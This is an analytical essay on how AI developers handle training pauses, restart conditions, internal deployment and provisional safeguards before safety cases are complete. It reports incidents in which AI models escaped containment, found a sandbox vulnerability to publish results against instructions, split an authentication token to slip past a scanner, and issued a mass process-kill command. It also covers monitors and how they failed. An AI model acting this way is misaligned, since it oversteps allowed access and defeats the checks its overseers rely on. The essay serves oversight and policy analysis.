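Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The report was more useful to outsiders than a bare declaration would have been. But Anthropic had made the promise outside the policy, so its publication does not show that precaution reliably leads to a full safety case.

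The objection is weaker when precautionary activation triggers the same duties as a proven crossing, as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy. Once the company treated Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold, the policy required a report arguing that the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and renewed approval at least once a year. OpenAI's framework does not define a precautionary status, so it is less clear what the company must do after invoking one. A rule could remove this uncertainty by requiring the full safety case within a fixed time of precautionary activation, whether or not a determination follows.

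The label also becomes less informative. If developers cannot rule out a threshold for any new model, outsiders lose one way to tell which models are dangerous. Developers may spend less on finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold, since the answer would no longer change which safeguards they use.

### How a late declaration would look from outside

Outsiders seldom see test results as they come in, so they have to judge from dates. The most obvious warning sign is a long gap between testing and announcement. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within days of the tests, and Anthropic once allowed itself about a month to test and decide, so a gap of several months would need explaining. But a developer can also avoid a gap by testing less often. METR lists evaluation schedules among the common elements of company policies, and outsiders can check whether developers follow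 them. Developers can also miss or change their schedules. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work.

It is harder to interpret a developer's decision when it repeatedly postpones saying whether a threshold has been crossed. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. This could equally be stalling or an honest account of a difficult measurement. A postponement would be more reassuring if the developer specified what evidence would settle the question and when it expected to have that evidence.

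If a company released a model on the day of the determination, there would be no interim period on paper, even if staff had been using the model for months. Astra came close to this, but OpenAI had disclosed its doubts weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their precautions for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, respectively, on the day of release. Those dates alone don't show whether a company acted as soon as it had doubts or waited months. Outsiders would also need to know when staff began using the model and when a test first raised concern.

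## Continuing, pausing and restarting training

Once a developer accepts that the interim period has begun, it must decide whether to continue training. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes later. A developer can stop one stage and continue the other. It can also stop work on the model that crossed the threshold while starting on its successor, or hold back its largest training runs while continuing smaller ones. Companies' written commitments often refer only to "development", which could mean any of these activities.

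### The clauses on training

The early company policies that METR compared all set conditions for halting development if the developer's safeguards are not good enough. They differ in what triggers the halt and what ends it.

When a model reaches Critical capability in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could arguably specify these in writing before building any of them. The framework partly closes this gap by separately requiring protections during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. On the most natural reading, OpenAI can resume training once it has written the standard, but working safeguards must be in place during that training. At the High threshold, OpenAI must add security controls but does not have to stop training.

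The clause could take effect very late for AI self-improvement. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached Critical in this area: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. A developer that waited for the second sign would have built about three new generations of model before it had to halt.

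OpenAI has treated release and training separately since the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked that this version had one threshold for deployment and another for further training. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. In rewriting the framework, OpenAI could define which work a halt covers.

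Anthropic started with a broader promise when it introduced its policy in September 2023, writing that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to scale them outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The condition depended only on Anthropic's own readiness. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic could not immediately provide the safeguards a model needed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would also pause the pretraining of any model at least as capable as that one until the company met the security standard.

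Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the automatic pause. Anthropic replaced it with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk across all its deployed models. Neither automatically stops a training run. In April, after readers had found some of the wording unclear, Anthropic added that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" development even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had also been true under version 3.0. Any company is free to pause its own development, so the addition did not restore the earlier obligation.

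The new arrangement got an early test in August 2026, when OpenAI paused training and Anthropic did not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to support its view that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Relying on a careful report may well be better than pausing automatically. But Anthropic's argument depends on its safeguards working, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

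Google DeepMind and Meta both published clauses on stopping development in February 2025. Google DeepMind's response plan "may involve" putting further development on hold until adequate mitigations are available. Meta promised to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on its list and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta's promise is firmer, but it is narrow because "uniquely" excludes a model whose help an attacker could get elsewhere.

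Most of these clauses rely on a list of dangers that the company draws up in advance. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours much stricter limits on AI development, argues that no such list can be complete, because a system that is profoundly alien or surpasses people in new ways will produce outcomes that nobody could have expected. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk that an approach poses to society and to halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. In principle, this would cover dangers missing from the list, but someone has to produce the estimate, and people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous would probably disagree about the estimate too.

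### Reasons to keep training

A safety case needs evidence about the model it describes, and training produces some of the safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, to better detect and discourage unsafe actions. It was also training models to be more honest about what they had done and what they could not do. A complete halt to training would have stopped this work too. A developer may sometimes need to train a replacement model. After a model got past its restrictions in September, OpenAI decided not to resume training it and planned a new run with better alignment methods.

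The need for evidence is a good argument for some training, but it does not justify every run. Gathering evidence about a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training, requires running it but not training it further. A developer can also test many alignment methods on a small scale first. OpenAI did roughly this in August when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to check its safeguards. The need for evidence does the least to justify the largest runs, which are likely to add the most capability. However, some failures appear only in larger models or longer tasks, so a developer that wants to go further eventually has to take a step that its existing evidence does not fully cover.

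Developers also argue that their rivals will not stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from the news site ai-today.org, OpenAI argues in a proposal published on 30 November that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading developers to act together, alongside government measures to change their incentives.

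Neither will be easy to get. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Companies that coordinate a slowdown also take a legal risk. TechSpot reports that public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

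The argument about rivals is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before the summer of 2026. It then did so twice within three months and resumed both times, so a leading company can evidently withstand a pause of a week or two, though it might not withstand one of a year. The argument also has no bearing on whether the model in training is safe. A developer might reasonably conclude that pausing while its rivals continue would do more harm than good, but it would then be accepting a risk that it had not shown to be low, and it should admit this in its safety case.

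### Reasons to stop

Training can cause harm before anyone deploys the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline on a search task got past the company's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The harm seems to have been slight. But OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the internet, and a model with worse aims or a different task could have done far more harm with the same access.

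This danger comes mainly from giving a model tools and a possible route to outside systems, neither of which is needed for pretraining on stored text. The incident is therefore a strong reason to stop tool-using runs until the developer has repaired its containment, but a weaker reason to stop all training. The risk of theft applies to training more generally, because every week of successful training makes the model's weights more valuable.

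Further training can also make an unfinished safety case obsolete, since the model may improve again while its developer is still redoing the tests. A developer can avoid this by writing the case for one checkpoint, so that it remains valid for that checkpoint however far later ones advance. This works fairly well for a release, since the developer can choose which checkpoint customers receive. It helps less with the risks of training, because the finished case doesn't cover the model the developer is still training.

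Anthropic has adopted a narrower restriction. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a 30 November post by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants researchers to have time to study each new model before it helps improve the next. Training can continue during those 14 days without the new model's help. Amodei acknowledges that the delay is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed earlier in the post. Reece thinks it would still prevent a runaway loop that nobody reviews. The delay is probably too short for writing a safety case, though.

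For a developer with an unfinished safety case, the hardest activity to defend is a large training run that gives a model tools and makes it more capable. Well-contained testing of an existing model is much easier to justify.

### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training eight days after the September incident, while its most capable models were still on hold. The documentation that OpenAI wants before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues is also due before one starts, according to 卜. The process has five main steps:

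1. The training team writes the documentation. It explains how the team will keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, contain it and monitor it. People and automated tools check the training data, while AI agents look for flawed exercises in which the model could earn a reward by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. Testers keep attacking the isolated environment and the systems around it, and the company stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
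2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.
4. During training, staff have a fixed time to respond to each high-priority alert. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
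5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company immediately begins a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to find out how the behaviour arose. They can remove parts of the training process, or repeatedly rerun the model from the same point, and see what changes. OpenAI also expects to publish the findings and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Tracing matters for a pause because stopping the original run does not remove data the model has already contributed to another run.

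The veto is a change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The head of safety alone could now stop a run. The reviewers are still not very independent, because they all work for the company and the research leaders who review the case are also responsible for the training. OpenAI wants the safety case and any incident response to count in those leaders' performance reviews. How much this changes their behaviour will depend on what else they get credit for, and a successful new model presumably counts for a lot.

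The dissenting report may be more useful than the veto. It assigns someone to disagree, so that person doesn't have to volunteer, and it produces a written objection that the training team must answer. The guidelines also provide for auditors with enough access to verify the case, and for oversight by internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI was still putting these early guidelines into practice and expected to revise them, and it can also waive them.

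### The pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026

The incident exposed a weakness in OpenAI's existing safety case. In its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about access was wrong, but the monitoring largely worked as expected, raising an alert within 15 minutes that a person acknowledged three minutes later. The safety case also depended on detection leading to a prompt stop, but TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown did not work and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

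The automatic pause in the guidelines, at least as 卜 describes it, would not have solved this problem, because it begins when nobody acknowledges an alert, and here someone did so almost at once. An acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert. By November OpenAI had a more direct arrangement, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and for research jobs OpenAI can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

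After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days from the incident to the restart on 1 October. The wider pause seems to have lasted only about six days, since Condon dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites.

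This pause was nevertheless broader than the one in August, when OpenAI continued its evaluations and smaller training runs. Stopping evaluations removes a source of evidence for the safety case, but it made sense here because evaluating a dangerous model also requires containment, and OpenAI no longer trusted its own.

OpenAI resumed training in offline environments, which was a much larger change than closing the particular gap the model had found. Without a live connection, a model has far fewer routes to the internet, so OpenAI depends less on having found every flaw in its filters. Offline training may be less realistic for some tasks, such as searching the web, but a stored copy of the web can partly replace the live one.

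OpenAI set the restart conditions and judged whether it had met them. It said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. In a separate statement quoted by Condon, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Neither statement names who would approve the restart or an outsider who would check the evidence. Under guidelines OpenAI published three days before the restart, several senior leaders would each have had a veto. But the company was still introducing that process, so the guidelines do not show who approved this restart.

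### What a usable restart condition contains

A restart condition sets out what a developer must show, and to whom, before it resumes paused work. OpenAI's September conditions varied in how easily they could be checked. A skilled tester could check whether OpenAI had closed a particular gap. The condition of more red-teaming had no stated pass mark, so OpenAI could have met it by doing the tests, whatever they found. Whether the condition of being "confident" was met would depend on who was judging. The August condition was vaguer still, since OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before its largest run but did not specify how much.

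A more useful condition starts from the assumption that failed. In September the obvious candidate was the assumption that the model could not reach the internet. The assumption about the automatic shutdown was at least as important, because its failure turned a brief breach into one lasting hours. OpenAI's published conditions covered the network gap but did not specifically mention the shutdown, which the company addressed later. A developer that pauses because of a test result, when nothing has gone wrong, can still name an assumption, such as that the model could not write a working attack without expert help.

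The developer then needs new evidence about that assumption. For a network gap, testers could have a model at least as capable as the one that escaped try to get out by other routes. For a shutdown system, staff could hold unannounced drills and record how long each run takes to stop. The developer should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because a team that has waited weeks to restart will be tempted to accept almost any result. Good results on a general alignment test would not be enough, because they provide little evidence about whether the shutdown works.

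Someone who does not depend on the run should then read the evidence. This could be the person inside the company who wrote the dissenting report, or an outside evaluator with access to the original records. A summary is a poor substitute for these records because the training team chooses what goes into it. An outside reader takes longer and may have to see information that would help attackers. For a pause of a few days, an internal reader may be the only practical choice, with an outsider checking the work soon afterwards.

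The condition also has to name the person who decides whether to restart. Giving several people vetoes can make a restart safer, but it can also leave it unclear who is responsible for going ahead. Each may assume that another has looked at the difficult part. A named decider can record why the evidence was enough and what doubts remained, and others can consult that record if the next run goes wrong.

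OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so it has good reason to write these conditions before the next incident. Its November proposal for the whole industry partly does this. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each shared threshold before continuing, and OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass, and that an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

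### When a pause is empty

A company can announce a pause in training that doesn't delay any of its work. Suppose a developer finishes a large training run in June and plans the next for October. In July it promises not to start another large run until its safeguards improve, and in September it announces that they have. It has kept its promise, and the next run can still start in October. The safeguards may be better, but the pause gave the developer no extra time to improve them.

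Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run in August delayed it, because OpenAI did not give the run's planned start date in its announcement. The run was already about two weeks late by then if it had been due to start in early August, but not yet late if the planned date was still to come. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused considerable delays to research, so the hold may well have caused a substantial delay.

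A pause can also stop some work but miss the work that matters most. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". The model that got past its restrictions in September was an internal research model, so another pause defined in the same way might not have covered it. A developer could also use the idle computers to pretrain a successor. It would still be keeping to the pause it announced, but might end the pause with a more capable model than the one it had been worried about.

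To judge a pause, outsiders need the schedule from before it, a list of what stopped and what continued, and an account of how the developer used its computers during the pause. OpenAI now publishes how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. A long halt in pretraining might show up in that record as slower improvement. A halt of a week or two probably would not, and a pause limited to reinforcement learning might leave no trace.

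## Using the model inside the company

A developer that pauses training or postpones a release can still let its own staff use the model. Internal deployment is the easiest activity to continue during the interim period because it requires no customers or launch and benefits the company immediately. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A company that kept its best model from its researchers would give up some of that speed.

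Internal deployment is also the hardest activity for outsiders to observe. When a company releases a model, customers can try it and independent testers can examine it, but records of staff use stay on the company's servers. Even important decisions can be easy to miss. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

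### What can go wrong before release

Staff use gives thieves more ways to reach a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI keeps a model in isolated environments during research, but once employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. The thief could be an outsider or an employee, and the model could also send data out itself. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use therefore looks especially for models that remove data or send confidential information to unauthorised destinations. In November Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its staff were already using advanced models on those systems, though the count means little without knowing how serious the issues were.

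A model can also take unauthorised actions that harm people outside the company. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It was undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, which is supposed to be more tightly contained than everyday staff use.

Using the model to help build the next one is a slower danger. In its filing, Anthropic warned that as Claude does more of the company's research, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can easily understand or control them. This gradual loss of understanding may not set off an alarm the way a break-in can. Withdrawing the model would also become harder as more of the company's research came to depend on it.

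### OpenAI's case of July 2026

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it stopped and then restarted staff use of one model. The general-purpose model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its actions. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

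In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to block outside access) and then published its speedrun method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

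In another case the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls had checked actions one at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

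OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, since forgetting them had been part of the problem. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. Letting the user decide makes false alarms easier to clear, but the user also wants the task finished.

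Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. Rating it low seems generous, since only a timeout prevented the damage. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

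The case supports OpenAI's argument that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because the replay set was small and OpenAI graded the results itself. It also shows that even a small, closely watched trial can affect people outside the company.

### Which rules apply before staff use

Of the three large developers, Google DeepMind ties safety cases to internal deployment most directly. It already reviewed safety cases before external launches. In September 2025, version 3.0 of its framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical capability levels for machine learning research.

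| Rule | Models it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those at a critical level for machine learning research | Review a safety case before large-scale internal deployment |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Those able to fully automate entry-level AI research | Write an affirmative case on misalignment once a model crosses the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Those at the Critical threshold in any tracked area | Sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even without plans to deploy |
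| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier models moving from research to staff use | Pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Those that advance the frontier | Wait 14 days before using the model to improve later ones |

Google DeepMind's focus on research models makes sense, because a model speeds up AI research mainly through use inside the company. The condition about scale is harder to defend. Use by a few employees probably won't speed up research much, but a model can escape its sandbox in a single run. OpenAI's July model was in limited use, so a rule that applied only to large-scale deployment might not have covered it.

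Anthropic's earlier rule, which it dropped in February 2026, had no condition about scale. It required an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic said the case was due once a model crossed the threshold, so the rule did not clearly require staff to wait for the case before using the model.

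In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. How far this restricts staff use depends on what counts as deployment. In the November document, OpenAI calls staff use "internal deployment" and requires a review before it starts.

Before that review, OpenAI tests how well aligned a model is and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI gives the internal version the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public one. Staff who use Codex must generally turn on a feature that sends potentially dangerous actions to them for approval.

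The November rule has an important advantage over a capability threshold: nobody has to decide first whether the model is dangerous. But a safety review can be much less demanding than a safety case. 日本時事新聞 describes the tests but mentions no pass mark, and reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, which suggests that the group does not have to. The replayed records also come from work with earlier models, so they would be least informative about a model like the one in July, which was more persistent than its predecessors.

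### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold in its current policy through the pace of progress, not through a model that could replace its research staff. The threshold is met this way when Anthropic observes or expects two years of AI progress, at the baseline rate, in a single year. Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

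Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close question for months. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from models in use on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

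Relying on expectations lets a company act before slow-moving benchmark results confirm a change. But it also means the interim period doesn't apply to any particular model. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. A determination about future models may not trigger Anthropic's 30-day duty to report publicly on models it has deployed internally.

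Under its policy, Anthropic plans for an "eyes on everything" state at this threshold, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from employees and from the AI systems themselves. It also plans security research and systematic alignment assessments. These measures should help Anthropic understand how it uses its models internally, but as Zinner describes them, they do not bar staff from using a model before its safety case is complete. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further.

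### The 14-day waiting period

Twenty days later, Amodei announced a restriction that does make some staff wait. Anthropic will delay using a new frontier model in capabilities research by 14 days. He called the rule an experiment and a "first small step", and may lengthen the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

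The wait begins when a model advances the frontier, whether or not it has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic therefore doesn't first have to determine that a threshold has been crossed, which avoids the arguments over wording and test results that can delay that determination. But Anthropic still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, which could also be difficult for a company that improves its models in many small steps.

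The restriction also covers only one kind of use. Employees can still test the model, look for security flaws with it or use it for safety research, all of which could produce evidence for a safety case. The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw, since a tool that runs experiments faster may help both safety and capabilities researchers. The wait also ends on a set date, whatever the researchers have found by then. They get time to look for problems, but there is no stated standard they must meet before the model starts helping to build its successor.

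For federal law, Amodei proposes a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start deploying a new frontier model internally.

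Amodei's main reason for a waiting period is that AI already helps to build AI, and nobody has a clear rule for how much help is too much. Anthropic has used models for years to do routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model could build its successor, and that model the next, without humans taking part or understanding the process. Amodei considers this dangerous and thinks it may soon be possible. A waiting period allows the routine work but keeps each new model out of AI development for a while. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

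### Objections to the waiting period

Critics mostly accept that a wait is better than none, but object that 14 days is far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that no progress is made during the waits.

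Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more positive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but recommends a period longer than even 60 to 90 days. The group's model projects how much each wait would delay two milestones if developers applied it to every improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
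|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day one. It uses the same group's model, so its figures are not independent confirmation. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

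In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. None of these estimates comes close to a year, which is a serious weakness by his measure. But a wait also gives people a chance to study a model before it starts changing the company's research, and 14 days is useful for that if the failures appear quickly. Failures like those of July, which emerged when people used the model on long tasks, may take longer to find.

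In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the whole plan. He argues that Amodei asserts, without really showing, that good operations and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even the best practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If that is right, a developer could observe every waiting period and still end up with a model it can't control. Lifland similarly believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

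In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and its benefits are great. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These arguments are a better reply to the call to stop than to the call for a longer wait.

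The argument for waiting only 14 days instead of 60 is based on competition. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would mean a delay of about two months, which could erase much of any lead Anthropic has. Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, and someone who doubts that it is has little reason to accept the shorter wait.

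### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to its internal information, but are not its employees. They are the main way for outsiders to learn about a model that only staff can use. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

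Those redactions can be extensive. METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's determination five days later rested on expectations about future models, so outsiders could not check much of its basis.

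OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read records of earlier training and testing, selected alignment tests and safety case documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stresses that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce can request more access and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses.

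The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The public has no other independent source of information about those models, so the restriction matters most during the interim period. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, which gives it evidence that does not come from OpenAI's own staff. The public will have to wait for results at least until the company releases the model.

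For now, outsiders also depend on what companies disclose about their own failures. OpenAI says it investigates every breakdown in its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

Embedded evaluators may also struggle to keep up with the schedule for internal use. METR's study used 11 weeks of data and Transluce's pilot will take six weeks, while Anthropic's wait lasts two weeks. An embedded team could start examining a new model on the first day, but unless it worked much faster than either project, Anthropic's researchers could be using the model to build its successor well before the evaluators had finished.

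## Releasing the model with provisional safeguards

A developer earns little money directly from its own staff using a model, so it has good reason to sell a finished model before the safety case is complete. A developer that does so has to rely on provisional safeguards, which limit what the model will answer or who can use it.

### Blocking, fallback, monitoring and vetting

Blocking a whole subject is usually the quickest safeguard to build, because a filter that only recognises biology needs much less training and testing than one that separates dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. However, it also blocks harmless answers that students, doctors and researchers need. A developer can reduce this problem by passing the blocked requests to an older, weaker model whose risks it has already assessed.

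Heavier monitoring lets the model keep answering questions on the subject. The developer looks for misuse as it happens or in stored records, which helps against attackers who split a dangerous task into many innocent-looking requests. But the alarm may come after the model has answered. A more sensitive monitor also produces more false alarms, so real ones may wait longer for review unless the developer adds people to check them.

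A developer can also release the model to vetted users first, often with fewer restrictions, because security teams need functions that a public filter blocks. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic called vetting a "compensating control". The company would judge whether a partner was trustworthy and the intended use beneficial, and could then relax its usual safeguards for that partner.

Anthropic combined all these methods on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. Classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, screened Fable's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the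 user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

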